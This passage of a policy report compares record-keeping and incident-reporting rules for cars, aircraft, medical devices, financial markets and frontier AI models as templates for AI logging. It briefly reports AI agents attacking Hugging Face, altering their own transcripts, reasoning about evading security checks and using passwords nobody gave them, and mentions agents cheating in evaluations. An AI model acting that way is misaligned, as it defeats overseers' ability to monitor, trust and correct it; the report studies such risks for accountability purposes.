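Regulation 157 is less exact about storage. It sets no minimum number of entries, although according to a footnote, one country was considering 2,500, meant to cover six months of use. That would allow about 14 entries a day. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The data must survive a severe crash and remain retrievable if the car loses its main power supply. The regulation also requires protection against manipulation, such as erasure, but manufacturers choose the method.

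National law determines who may read the data. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) working party on automated vehicles, which develops these rules, agreed that people could use the data to settle liability but that this was not the data's main purpose.

### Cars with no driver to question

SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that if a fully automated car crashes, the driving system may be the only source of information about what happened. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for such systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts that contain the rules, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months.

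The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale, so records from the road matter more. The UK has taken part in the UN group that defines the data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the data as serving both safety monitoring and incident investigation.

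UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* would keep the timestamped events, such as the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, and add continuous data around a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data. According to UNECE, the drafters later moved this guidance into annexes of the new rules. In April, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed a correction making images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. UNECE records that amendments in May inserted the word "Mandatory" in the relevant annex, and its *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the working party adopted them.

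Images can show what a list of control changes can't, such as a pedestrian the software misclassified. The seconds after the event also matter, because the car may move again.

Companies may store some of this data outside the vehicle. Draft provisions in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* call for it to be readily retrievable wherever it is stored, through an interface that follows a public standard. The provisions would also give users more access to records than most rules on AI records do. In cars with manual controls, the display would have to show when the system was switched on and off, although data-protection rules could restrict access to the exact times.

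In February 2026, the group working on the details had still not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage, and it postponed a decision on event data recorders for automated cars, according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

None of this binds US manufacturers at home. NHTSA treats crash recorders and data storage for automated driving as separate matters, and it declined to add an engineering standard for automated-driving storage to its crash recorder rule. If the US votes for a global regulation on such storage, NHTSA must start a process to consider adopting it, but it is not required to issue a rule.

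### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 does require named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting just because the software handed back control at the last moment.

NHTSA relaxed the order in its third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was that a vehicle needed towing.

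Each crash report identifies the vehicle, place and conditions, and includes a written account. It also lists any other evidence, such as video or crash recorder data, but doesn't have to include it. Together, the reports can reveal patterns, such as one company's cars repeatedly hitting parked emergency vehicles. For a single crash, NHTSA's first information is what the company chooses to write.

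### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Engineers whom Cruise later hired were able to determine from the car's records why it had dragged the pedestrian. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to move out of traffic. Cruise's staff also had video of the dragging by the next morning.

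Cruise's first written report to NHTSA and its update ten days later described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise staff tried to play the video in meetings with officials, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise described what the officials had missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it hadn't seen the end of the video until it obtained a full copy on October 13. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

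In a September 2024 consent order, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for the incomplete reports and put the company under closer supervision. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

More logging would not have helped here, because Cruise already had the relevant data. NHTSA would have depended less on the company if the order had required Cruise to submit the video with the report. The draft UN rules require cars to capture images but largely leave it to other laws to determine who receives them.

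### The file Tesla said it didn't have

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs had to find the evidence themselves. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a dropped phone.

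A standard crash recorder could show the speed and the accelerator position, both of which suggested the driver was at fault. To argue that Autopilot was also at fault, the plaintiffs wanted to know what its cameras had detected and whether it had warned him. According to evidence they presented at trial, the car had sent a file with this information to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the file. It acknowledged receiving the file after their experts found traces of the upload on the car's Autopilot computer, but denied hiding the data on purpose.

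On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

US law treats data in an event data recorder as the property of the car's owner or lessee, and lists exceptions that let others read it. That protects the owner's privacy, but it did little to help Benavides's family, because they didn't own the car and the most valuable file was on Tesla's servers rather than in the recorder. Families with less money or less persistent experts might never have discovered that the file existed.

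### Why flight recorders work

Aircraft investigators rarely have such disputes. US rules require newer airliners to record 88 parameters and keep at least 25 hours of flight data. They specify each parameter's range, accuracy and sampling interval. For example, recorders must sample altitude once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second. The required parameters include whether the autopilot was on and in which mode, which NHTSA's rule for cars still omits.

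A flight recorder's memory unit is designed to survive a crash that destroys the aircraft. Under the usual industry specification, it must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. A beacon helps searchers find it under water.

Even this system can lose evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the incident before investigators retrieved it. Later that year, Congress required 25-hour voice recorders.

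Legal arrangements are at least as important as the hardware. Countries in the international civil aviation system agree to investigate accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. In the US, the NTSB can enter the site, take the recorders and demand documents. The manufacturer and airline usually contribute experts, but the NTSB runs the inquiry and decides the probable cause. By contrast, METR could study the attack on Hugging Face only on terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

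Companies and pilots get some protection in return. The NTSB may not publish cockpit voice recordings. In a lawsuit for damages, the parties can use factual material from its inquiry as evidence, but not its conclusions about the cause. This encourages candour, but an injured passenger has to prove the case separately.

AI makes the fixed list harder to maintain. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists or teams up with pilots and other staff. Under this guidance, developers should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with users. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, building on this work.

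Under the guidance, each developer must work out which AI parameters an explanation would require. There is no universal list, because a system that spots runways in camera images has little in common with one that suggests a diversion airport. Article 12 takes a similar approach. The major difference is that an aviation authority normally examines the developer's choice before anyone flies with the system, while most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own.

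### Medical devices: report the harm

Under US medical-device rules, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a serious public health risk. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. EU reporting deadlines for medical devices range from two to 15 days, as do those for high-risk AI.

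Neither the US nor the EU has a general list of what an AI medical device must log during use. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends plans for monitoring performance after sale, and its cybersecurity guidance recommends logs of security events. Neither document requires a device to store each patient's input and the result. The EU's medical-device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products but specifies no log fields. The logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act is due to apply from August 2028 to AI medical devices that need outside assessment, unless the Commission uses its new power to limit it.

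Reporting works well when somebody can see that a device failed, as when a pump's motor stops and a nurse notices. Suppose instead that an AI tool flags brain scans with signs of bleeding and is known to catch 95 percent of cases. Among 2,000 patients with a bleed, it should miss 100. If an update lowers its detection rate to 90 percent, it should miss 200.

When the software misses a single bleed, it doesn't look like a malfunction, because doctors expect some misses. Each hospital sees only a few, and a doctor who overlooked the same bleed may not think to blame the software. To find the fault, the manufacturer would need the result for each scan, the software version and the patient's eventual diagnosis. The result and version would take up almost no space in a log, but the diagnosis is in the hospital's files, so the manufacturer would need a data-sharing agreement to get it.

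One patient's family would need less, mainly the scan, the tool's result and the time a doctor saw it. An incident report filed weeks later may contain none of them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A crash recorder works because engineers know in advance which measurements matter, since physics limits what a car can do, and because a sudden change in speed triggers the recorder to save them. Most uses of general-purpose AI have no comparable set of measurements or trigger.

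Even in vehicles, it isn't always clear what should trigger recording. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by OICA and CLEPA, two trade associations for vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, argues that several of the triggers proposed for trucks are unreliable signs of a crash. One of them, sudden deceleration, is so sensitive that a truck would struggle to store all the resulting data for several months. The associations have an interest in recording less, but the technical problem is real, because a heavy truck can hit a cyclist with hardly any change in speed.

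With an AI agent, both conditions are largely absent. The decisive input may be one sentence on a web page, which nobody could have listed in advance as a parameter to record. The harm may also develop slowly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages before the attack began, so a recorder that saved only the last 20 seconds would have captured the break-in but missed how they organised it. Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. In Dana's case, the score was produced in an instant, but discrimination would be visible only across hundreds of applicants.

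Text is easy to store in full, so the complete logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping for a short period could serve as a much longer buffer. Events such as a user's complaint or an agent using a password nobody gave it could then trigger longer retention.

Regulation 157 may be a better model for AI agents than the event data recorder. Its list is short because it concentrates on who was in control, which also matters when an agent can spend money or change software. A rule could require an entry with the model version and the time whenever an agent gains a permission, asks for approval, receives it or continues without it. These entries would show which person or company could have stopped the agent, though they wouldn't explain why it acted as it did.

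The investigator's powers would be the easiest part of aviation law to adapt, since they don't depend on knowing which parameters to record. A public body could have the right to enter a company's offices, run the model involved and order the company to preserve its records. Without its own experts, it would have to rely on the developer to interpret the data. Someone in the position of Benavides's family would need a separate right to the records about their own case, because an inquiry meant to prevent the next accident may never answer questions about compensation.

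## Financial markets: records for reconstructing a system-wide failure

Financial regulators sometimes have to explain a failure in which software from many firms interacted within seconds, and each firm recorded only its own part. They had to do this after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share indices fell about 5 percent in five minutes and soon rebounded. More than 300 stocks and funds lost over 60 percent of their price, and some shares that had been trading at $30 or more sold for a penny.

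### A rule that fed on itself

The regulators traced the crash to a sale in the futures market. To protect itself against falling share prices, a fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* values them at about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

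The algorithm tried to sell 9 percent as many contracts each minute as had traded in the minute before. After a minute in which 10,000 contracts traded, it would try to sell 900. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until 100,000 had traded, it would try to sell 9,000, even though nobody had become more willing to own them. According to *The Flash Crash*, a journal article that quotes the official report, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds.

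The algorithm had followed its instructions, so a software error log at the fund company would probably have been empty. To understand the crash, investigators needed to see how other market participants had responded.

### Five months to rebuild one day

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, shared the work. Their staffs issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within twelve days, but could not yet identify the cause.

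The E-mini trades on a single exchange, and by early July the CFTC had analysed its full order book, the list of all outstanding offers to buy and sell. Shares trade on many exchanges and private venues. The SEC needed nearly five months to rebuild their order books, and even then its data covered only an estimated 90 percent of the day's activity. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes the problems with this reconstruction.

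Its staff first tried to combine the records that exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, already kept, but could not reliably remove duplicates. If a broker records an order to sell 500 shares and an exchange records the same order under another number, an analyst may count 1,000 shares for sale. Staff also could not put events from different sources in the right order. They eventually bought or requested order-book data from four exchanges and merged more than 5.3 billion records.

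It was also hard to tell who was trading. Most existing audit trails named the broker but not the customer, and one customer could appear under different names at different brokers. The main system for requesting customers' trades from brokers gave the date of each trade but not the time.

The finished reconstruction showed that buyers had disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the stock market. Regulators could not have known this without a reliable record of the order of events.

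The official account left out Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash, even though they can study detailed records of that day's trading.

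### Following one order

The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. Mary Schapiro, then its chair, wanted regulators to receive in real time most of the data needed to reconstruct such an event, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'*. After the industry objected, the final 2012 rule allowed firms to report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

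Brokers and exchanges must report each stage in the life of an order for shares or listed options. In this invented example, a customer sells 1,000 shares:

| Recorded time | Reported by | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:42:10.120 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order | Customer C7, order A51 |
| 2:42:10.128 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A51, sent as R9 |
| 2:42:10.111 | Broker B | Accepts it | R9, now B77 |
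| 2:42:10.115 | Broker B | Sends 600 shares to Exchange 1 and 400 to Exchange 2 | B77, sent as R20 and R21 |
| 2:42:10.137 | Exchange 1 | Sells 600 shares | R20 |
| 2:42:10.138 | Exchange 2 | Sells 100 shares | R21 |
| 2:42:11.900 | Exchange 2 | Cancels the remaining 300 | R21 |

Each firm uses its own order number, but both sides of every handover report the same reference. The central database uses these references to join A51 to B77 and then to the two exchanges, and gives the whole chain one identifier. The SEC first proposed that an order carry a single number from start to finish, but it dropped that requirement and asked only that the database be able to link the events.

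Broker B appears to have accepted the order 17 milliseconds before Broker A sent it, because Broker B's clock was 20 milliseconds slow. The rules allow most brokers' clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. Investigators can still use the shared reference R9 to tell which event came first. But they can rely only on the clocks to tell whether this sale came before an unrelated one at Broker C, and two brokers' clocks can be 100 milliseconds apart.

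The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) sets out the timetable. The firms would report a Monday sale by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and regulators could read the raw data by Wednesday morning. The firms would correct errors by Thursday morning, and the corrected, linked version would be ready the following Tuesday. Under FINRA's older system, if one broker reported sending an order and another never reported receiving it, neither had to fix the mismatch.

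Regulators can also follow customer C7 across brokers without knowing the person's name. The broker turns the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code, and a separate part of the system turns that code into a second one. To learn who C7 is, a regulator has to ask the broker. This works less well for foreigners, because someone who gives different identity documents to different brokers may receive several codes.

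A more basic gap is that the audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have contained the fund company's E-mini orders or Sarao's. Regulators investigating a similar crash today would have the stock market's records within days but would still have to combine them with the futures exchange's data.

### Fourteen years, and three times the expected cost

The SEC approved a detailed plan for the audit trail in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA, which had to build it, replaced their first contractor in 2019 and did not report the system complete until July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

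In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Trading had grown far faster than planned, and the database received 154 trillion events in 2024, when the plan had anticipated 14.6 trillion records a year. Cuts have since reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

Some of the savings come from deleting data sooner. The operators may now delete most data after three years, and option market makers' quotes after six months. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, so in a comparable stock-market case they might find that the central copy had been deleted.

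The industry has also fought over who should pay for the audit trail. A federal appeals court struck down one funding arrangement in July 2025. The SEC approved another in March 2026, and trade groups challenged it the same month. In a separate suit in Texas, investors dispute the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all.

Critics of the database also object to what it could reveal about ordinary investors. The original plan called for social security numbers, names and addresses. The SEC removed these requirements in stages, the last in January 2026. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, who called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The audit trail's operators have also suggested abolishing customer codes. Exchanges and brokers replied that regulators would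 then have to send many more manual requests, as they did in 2010.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail and funding it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and during the day, and keep logs of those checks for at least three years. If the logs showed that a broker's clock had been 20 milliseconds slow, an investigator could correct the times that broker reported.

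Comments are due by January 25, 2027. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chair Atkins (2026) expected the transition to last until late 2027. Groups that rarely agree about the audit trail support the takeover. FINRA (2026) defends the audit trail as essential to market oversight, while *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, criticizes its cost overruns and data risks. Public funding should give the SEC a stronger reason to control costs. It would also make the system's capacity depend on each year's budget, and funding for a database meant for rare crashes is easy to cut in a calm year.

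### Naming the algorithm

The EU has no equivalent central database of orders. Under MiFID II, market rules that have applied since 2018, trading venues keep order records in a common set of fields and give them to national authorities on request. High-frequency traders must keep their own time-sequenced records of every order, including cancellations.

| | US audit trail | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
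| Location of order records | One central database | Each venue and high-frequency trader |
| Permitted clock error | 50 milliseconds for most brokers, 0.1 for exchanges | 0.1 milliseconds for high-frequency traders and the fastest venues, 1 for other algorithmic trading |
| Identifier for the deciding algorithm | Not among the fields the SEC listed in 2012 | Required |
| Retention | Three years for most data | Five years |

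The most relevant difference for AI is that EU order records identify algorithms. One field contains a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm, and another contains a code for the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier and may not reuse that identifier later. If ten firms' prices collapsed together, a regulator could find out which algorithms had placed the orders before asking anyone for an explanation.

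Firms could struggle to apply this to a trading agent built on a language model. The agent's behaviour can change when someone edits its instructions or the developer updates the model, even if the firm's own software stays the same. The rules are unclear on whether either change makes it a new algorithm. A cautious firm would assign a new code after both kinds of change.

EU firms that use trading algorithms must also record material changes to the software, with the time and nature of each change, who made it and who approved it. The collapse of the US broker Knight Capital shows how useful this can be. On August 1, 2012, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Trade records alone would not have explained the failure, which happened because a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight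 servers, and the eighth still ran an old function that kept sending orders.

### When a broker's chatbot gives advice

Other financial records exist mainly to help firms supervise their staff and settle disputes with customers. SEC rules require US brokers to record each order, the details of each customer's account, and the messages they send and receive about their business. Since 2023, brokers have been able to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and deletion, protections that most AI records lack.

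Suppose a broker's chatbot tells Luis, a retired bus driver, that an exchange-traded bond fund "can't lose money". He buys $40,000 of it and loses $9,000. The audit trail would record that a customer, identified by a code, bought the fund at 10:15, but it would not include the advice. As evidence, Luis needs the conversation and the broker's record of how much risk he had said he could accept.

The broker generally has to keep business messages for three years, but FINRA's arbitration service accepts claims up to six years after the event. Luis could therefore bring a valid claim after the broker had deleted the conversation, much as a refused borrower can. The rule on messages may also not cover the chatbot's hidden instructions or the documents it consulted, which would help show whether the broker had instructed it to promote the fund.

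US regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules cover generative AI as they cover any other technology, and its staff treat a chatbot's messages to customers as the firm's own. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to check software that influences investors for conflicts of interest and keep records of what they found.

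FINRA came closer to describing an AI log in its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025. The report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It warns that AI agents' multi-step reasoning can make results difficult to trace, and suggests that firms track agents' actions and decisions and consider where to require human approval. The report creates no new legal duties. SEC examiners also planned to check in 2026 whether firms had adequate policies for supervising AI, but their published priorities do not list the records a firm should have.

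This leaves brokers with exact rules for recording the orders an agent places, but only suggestions for recording most of what led to them. Suppose ten brokers rent the same language model, and one morning it generates recommendations to sell for thousands of customers. Regulators could use the audit trail to identify the surge in sell orders and the brokers that placed them, but they would depend on each firm's own logs to connect those orders to one model.

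### Shared references for AI agents

AI developers could adopt the audit trail's shared references without its database. When one company's agent hands a task to another's, both companies could log the same reference, the time and the model version. In the earlier example of the misread payslip, an investigator could then go directly from the lender's log to the income checker's. The draft ISO/IEC logging standard largely leaves such links to the provider. The audit trail works because both sides have to report, so an entry missing from one firm's records shows up in the other's.

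The case for central storage is weaker. An order has only a few dozen short fields, and even those caused a long dispute about privacy. Agents' transcripts can contain medical records, passwords and private letters. The EU's arrangement, with a common format and local storage, suits transcripts better, if authorities can quickly order companies to stop deleting them. A regulator might hold only the references, times and version numbers, and ask for the contents once it knew which companies were involved.

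Even complete links would not explain why a model had acted. In 2010, investigators could describe the selling algorithm in one sentence because a person had chosen its rule. A language model that sells has no such rule to read, so investigators would have to replay its decision.

To do that, they would need to recreate the model's inputs. In a crash, those include prices that change within milliseconds because of other firms' orders. A linked audit trail could supply much of this information, but a replay using only one firm's log would leave out most of the market activity its model was responding to.

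## Frontier-model laws and the EU Code of Practice

To replay an AI model's decisions, whether in a market crash or a hacking incident, investigators usually need help from the model's developer. The EU and three US states have adopted laws that place duties directly on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These laws mostly require developers to write safety policies, document their tests and report serious incidents. They require much less run-time logging, which records what a model does while it is running.

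### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, examples include loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

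Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and track, document and report serious incidents. The article does not mention logs.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how a provider can comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

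### Ten years of documents and five samples

The chapter's strongest requirements are for test records. Before a developer releases a model in the EU, it must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report covers the model's versions, its system prompt, its evaluation results, why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and how it decided to go ahead. The developer generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

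For at least 10 years after release, the developer must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. It must also track key decisions about risk. After a catastrophe, investigators could use these documents to find out whether a test had shown signs of the danger and, if so, who decided to proceed.

A description of a test contains much less information than its transcripts, though. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any runs that contribute materially to understanding a risk. If an agent looks for a way to cheat in 2 percent of its runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one of these is just under 10 percent (1 − 0.98^5). The AI Office would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. It can ask for a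 larger sample later, but it may not realize that it needs one.

### Before and after an incident

According to one of the chapter's recitals, relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of a serious incident. Developers therefore commit to having processes for documenting such information beforehand.

The chapter largely leaves the choice of methods to the developer. It gives 11 examples of ways to monitor a model after release, including privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, user feedback, and rewards for people who report flaws. A developer must take the examples into account but need not adopt them all.

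The contents of an incident report are much more definite. To the best of its knowledge, the developer must give:

- the start and end dates, the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events that led to the incident
- the model involved and the material showing its involvement
- its own response, and what it recommends the authorities do
- a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that contributed and any safeguards that failed
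- any related patterns it found through monitoring, such as earlier near misses

A developer must file its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The root cause analysis can come later. For example, a developer that learns on March 1 that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must file a first report by March 6 and an update by April 3. If it resolves the incident on April 20, the final report is due by June 19. It must keep the documentation for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later.

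That five-year retention period covers whatever the developer gathered while tracking and investigating the incident. If the developer had already deleted the transcripts when it discovered the attack, the report it kept would be incomplete.

These duties could also help in some consumer-harm disputes, because one person's death can count as a serious incident. A developer that had good reason to suspect its chatbot had led to a suicide would have to report the death within 10 days and document the conversation's role in it. The report goes to the authorities, not the family, but a court could later order the developer to disclose the underlying documents.

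### What the Commission can demand

The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 people.

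When the Commission requests information under Article 91 of the Act, it must state the request's purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. Under Article 92, it can request access to the source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. If a model falls within the Act, investigators might therefore be able to replay its behaviour, which METR could not do with OpenAI's research model, but the Commission could not obtain transcripts that no longer exist.

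### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and those above the revenue threshold must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

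As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

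A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This could fit in a paragraph, and the developer would not have to attach a transcript or identify the version of the model.

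A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its framework promised to keep test transcripts for two years, the state could penalize it for deleting them sooner, though the developer could avoid this risk by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

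An audit could improve records even if the law listed no log fields, because an auditor needs evidence that the developer did what it promised. But this depends on how thorough the audit is. An auditor who only compared a framework with the developer's written procedures would have no reason to read a transcript.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time logs | One suggested way to monitor a model | No express duty | No express duty |
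| Test records | Detailed descriptions for 10 years, some samples | Published summaries | Published summaries |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluations, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |

### The test records New York gave up

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more exact about test records. It would have required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a frontier model, and the results, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years.

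Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She argued for a common benchmark with California, and technology companies also wanted to avoid different rules in each state. The amendments replaced much of the bill with language modelled on SB 53, and seem to have removed the duty to keep replicable test records. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

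The case for consistency is good for published documents, since nobody benefits from two versions of one framework. It is weaker for test records, because a developer that kept detailed records for New York would have broken no rule in California and would have needed most of those records anyway to describe its tests to the EU's AI Office.

The definition of an incident also changed. The 2025 bill defined incidents in terms of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered certain warning signs, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they showed an increased risk of such harm. The amended law uses California's four categories instead.

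The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so in California it could qualify only as deception of the developer. METR found that agents had altered some transcripts and reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but found little reasoning about hiding from people. Lawyers could dispute whether that was enough. The case would have been easier to make under New York's 2025 wording, because hundreds of agents had plainly done something nobody asked them to do.

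### Models that never leave the company

Most of the agents in that attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. Rules that apply only once a developer sells a model may not cover this kind of case.

California's law directly addresses large developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. These summaries could alert officials to a danger but would not help much in reconstructing an incident.

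The EU's Code is less consistent. Developers commit to managing risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and their frameworks must account for models they are developing or using. But they submit the Model Report when they place a model on the market, so the AI Office may never receive a report on a model that is never placed there.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Act itself covers internal models, a question Pistillo (2025) examines clause by clause in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service in the EU, and Pistillo argues that this can include making a system available to the provider's own staff there. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, but under one of its recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that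 system into service. Most useful internal agents have tools and permissions, so they count as systems.

On this reading, a coding assistant that a US developer gives to its engineers in Dublin could fall within the Act even if no customer ever uses it. Pistillo acknowledges that the question is open. The same recital excludes a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

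### The research exemption

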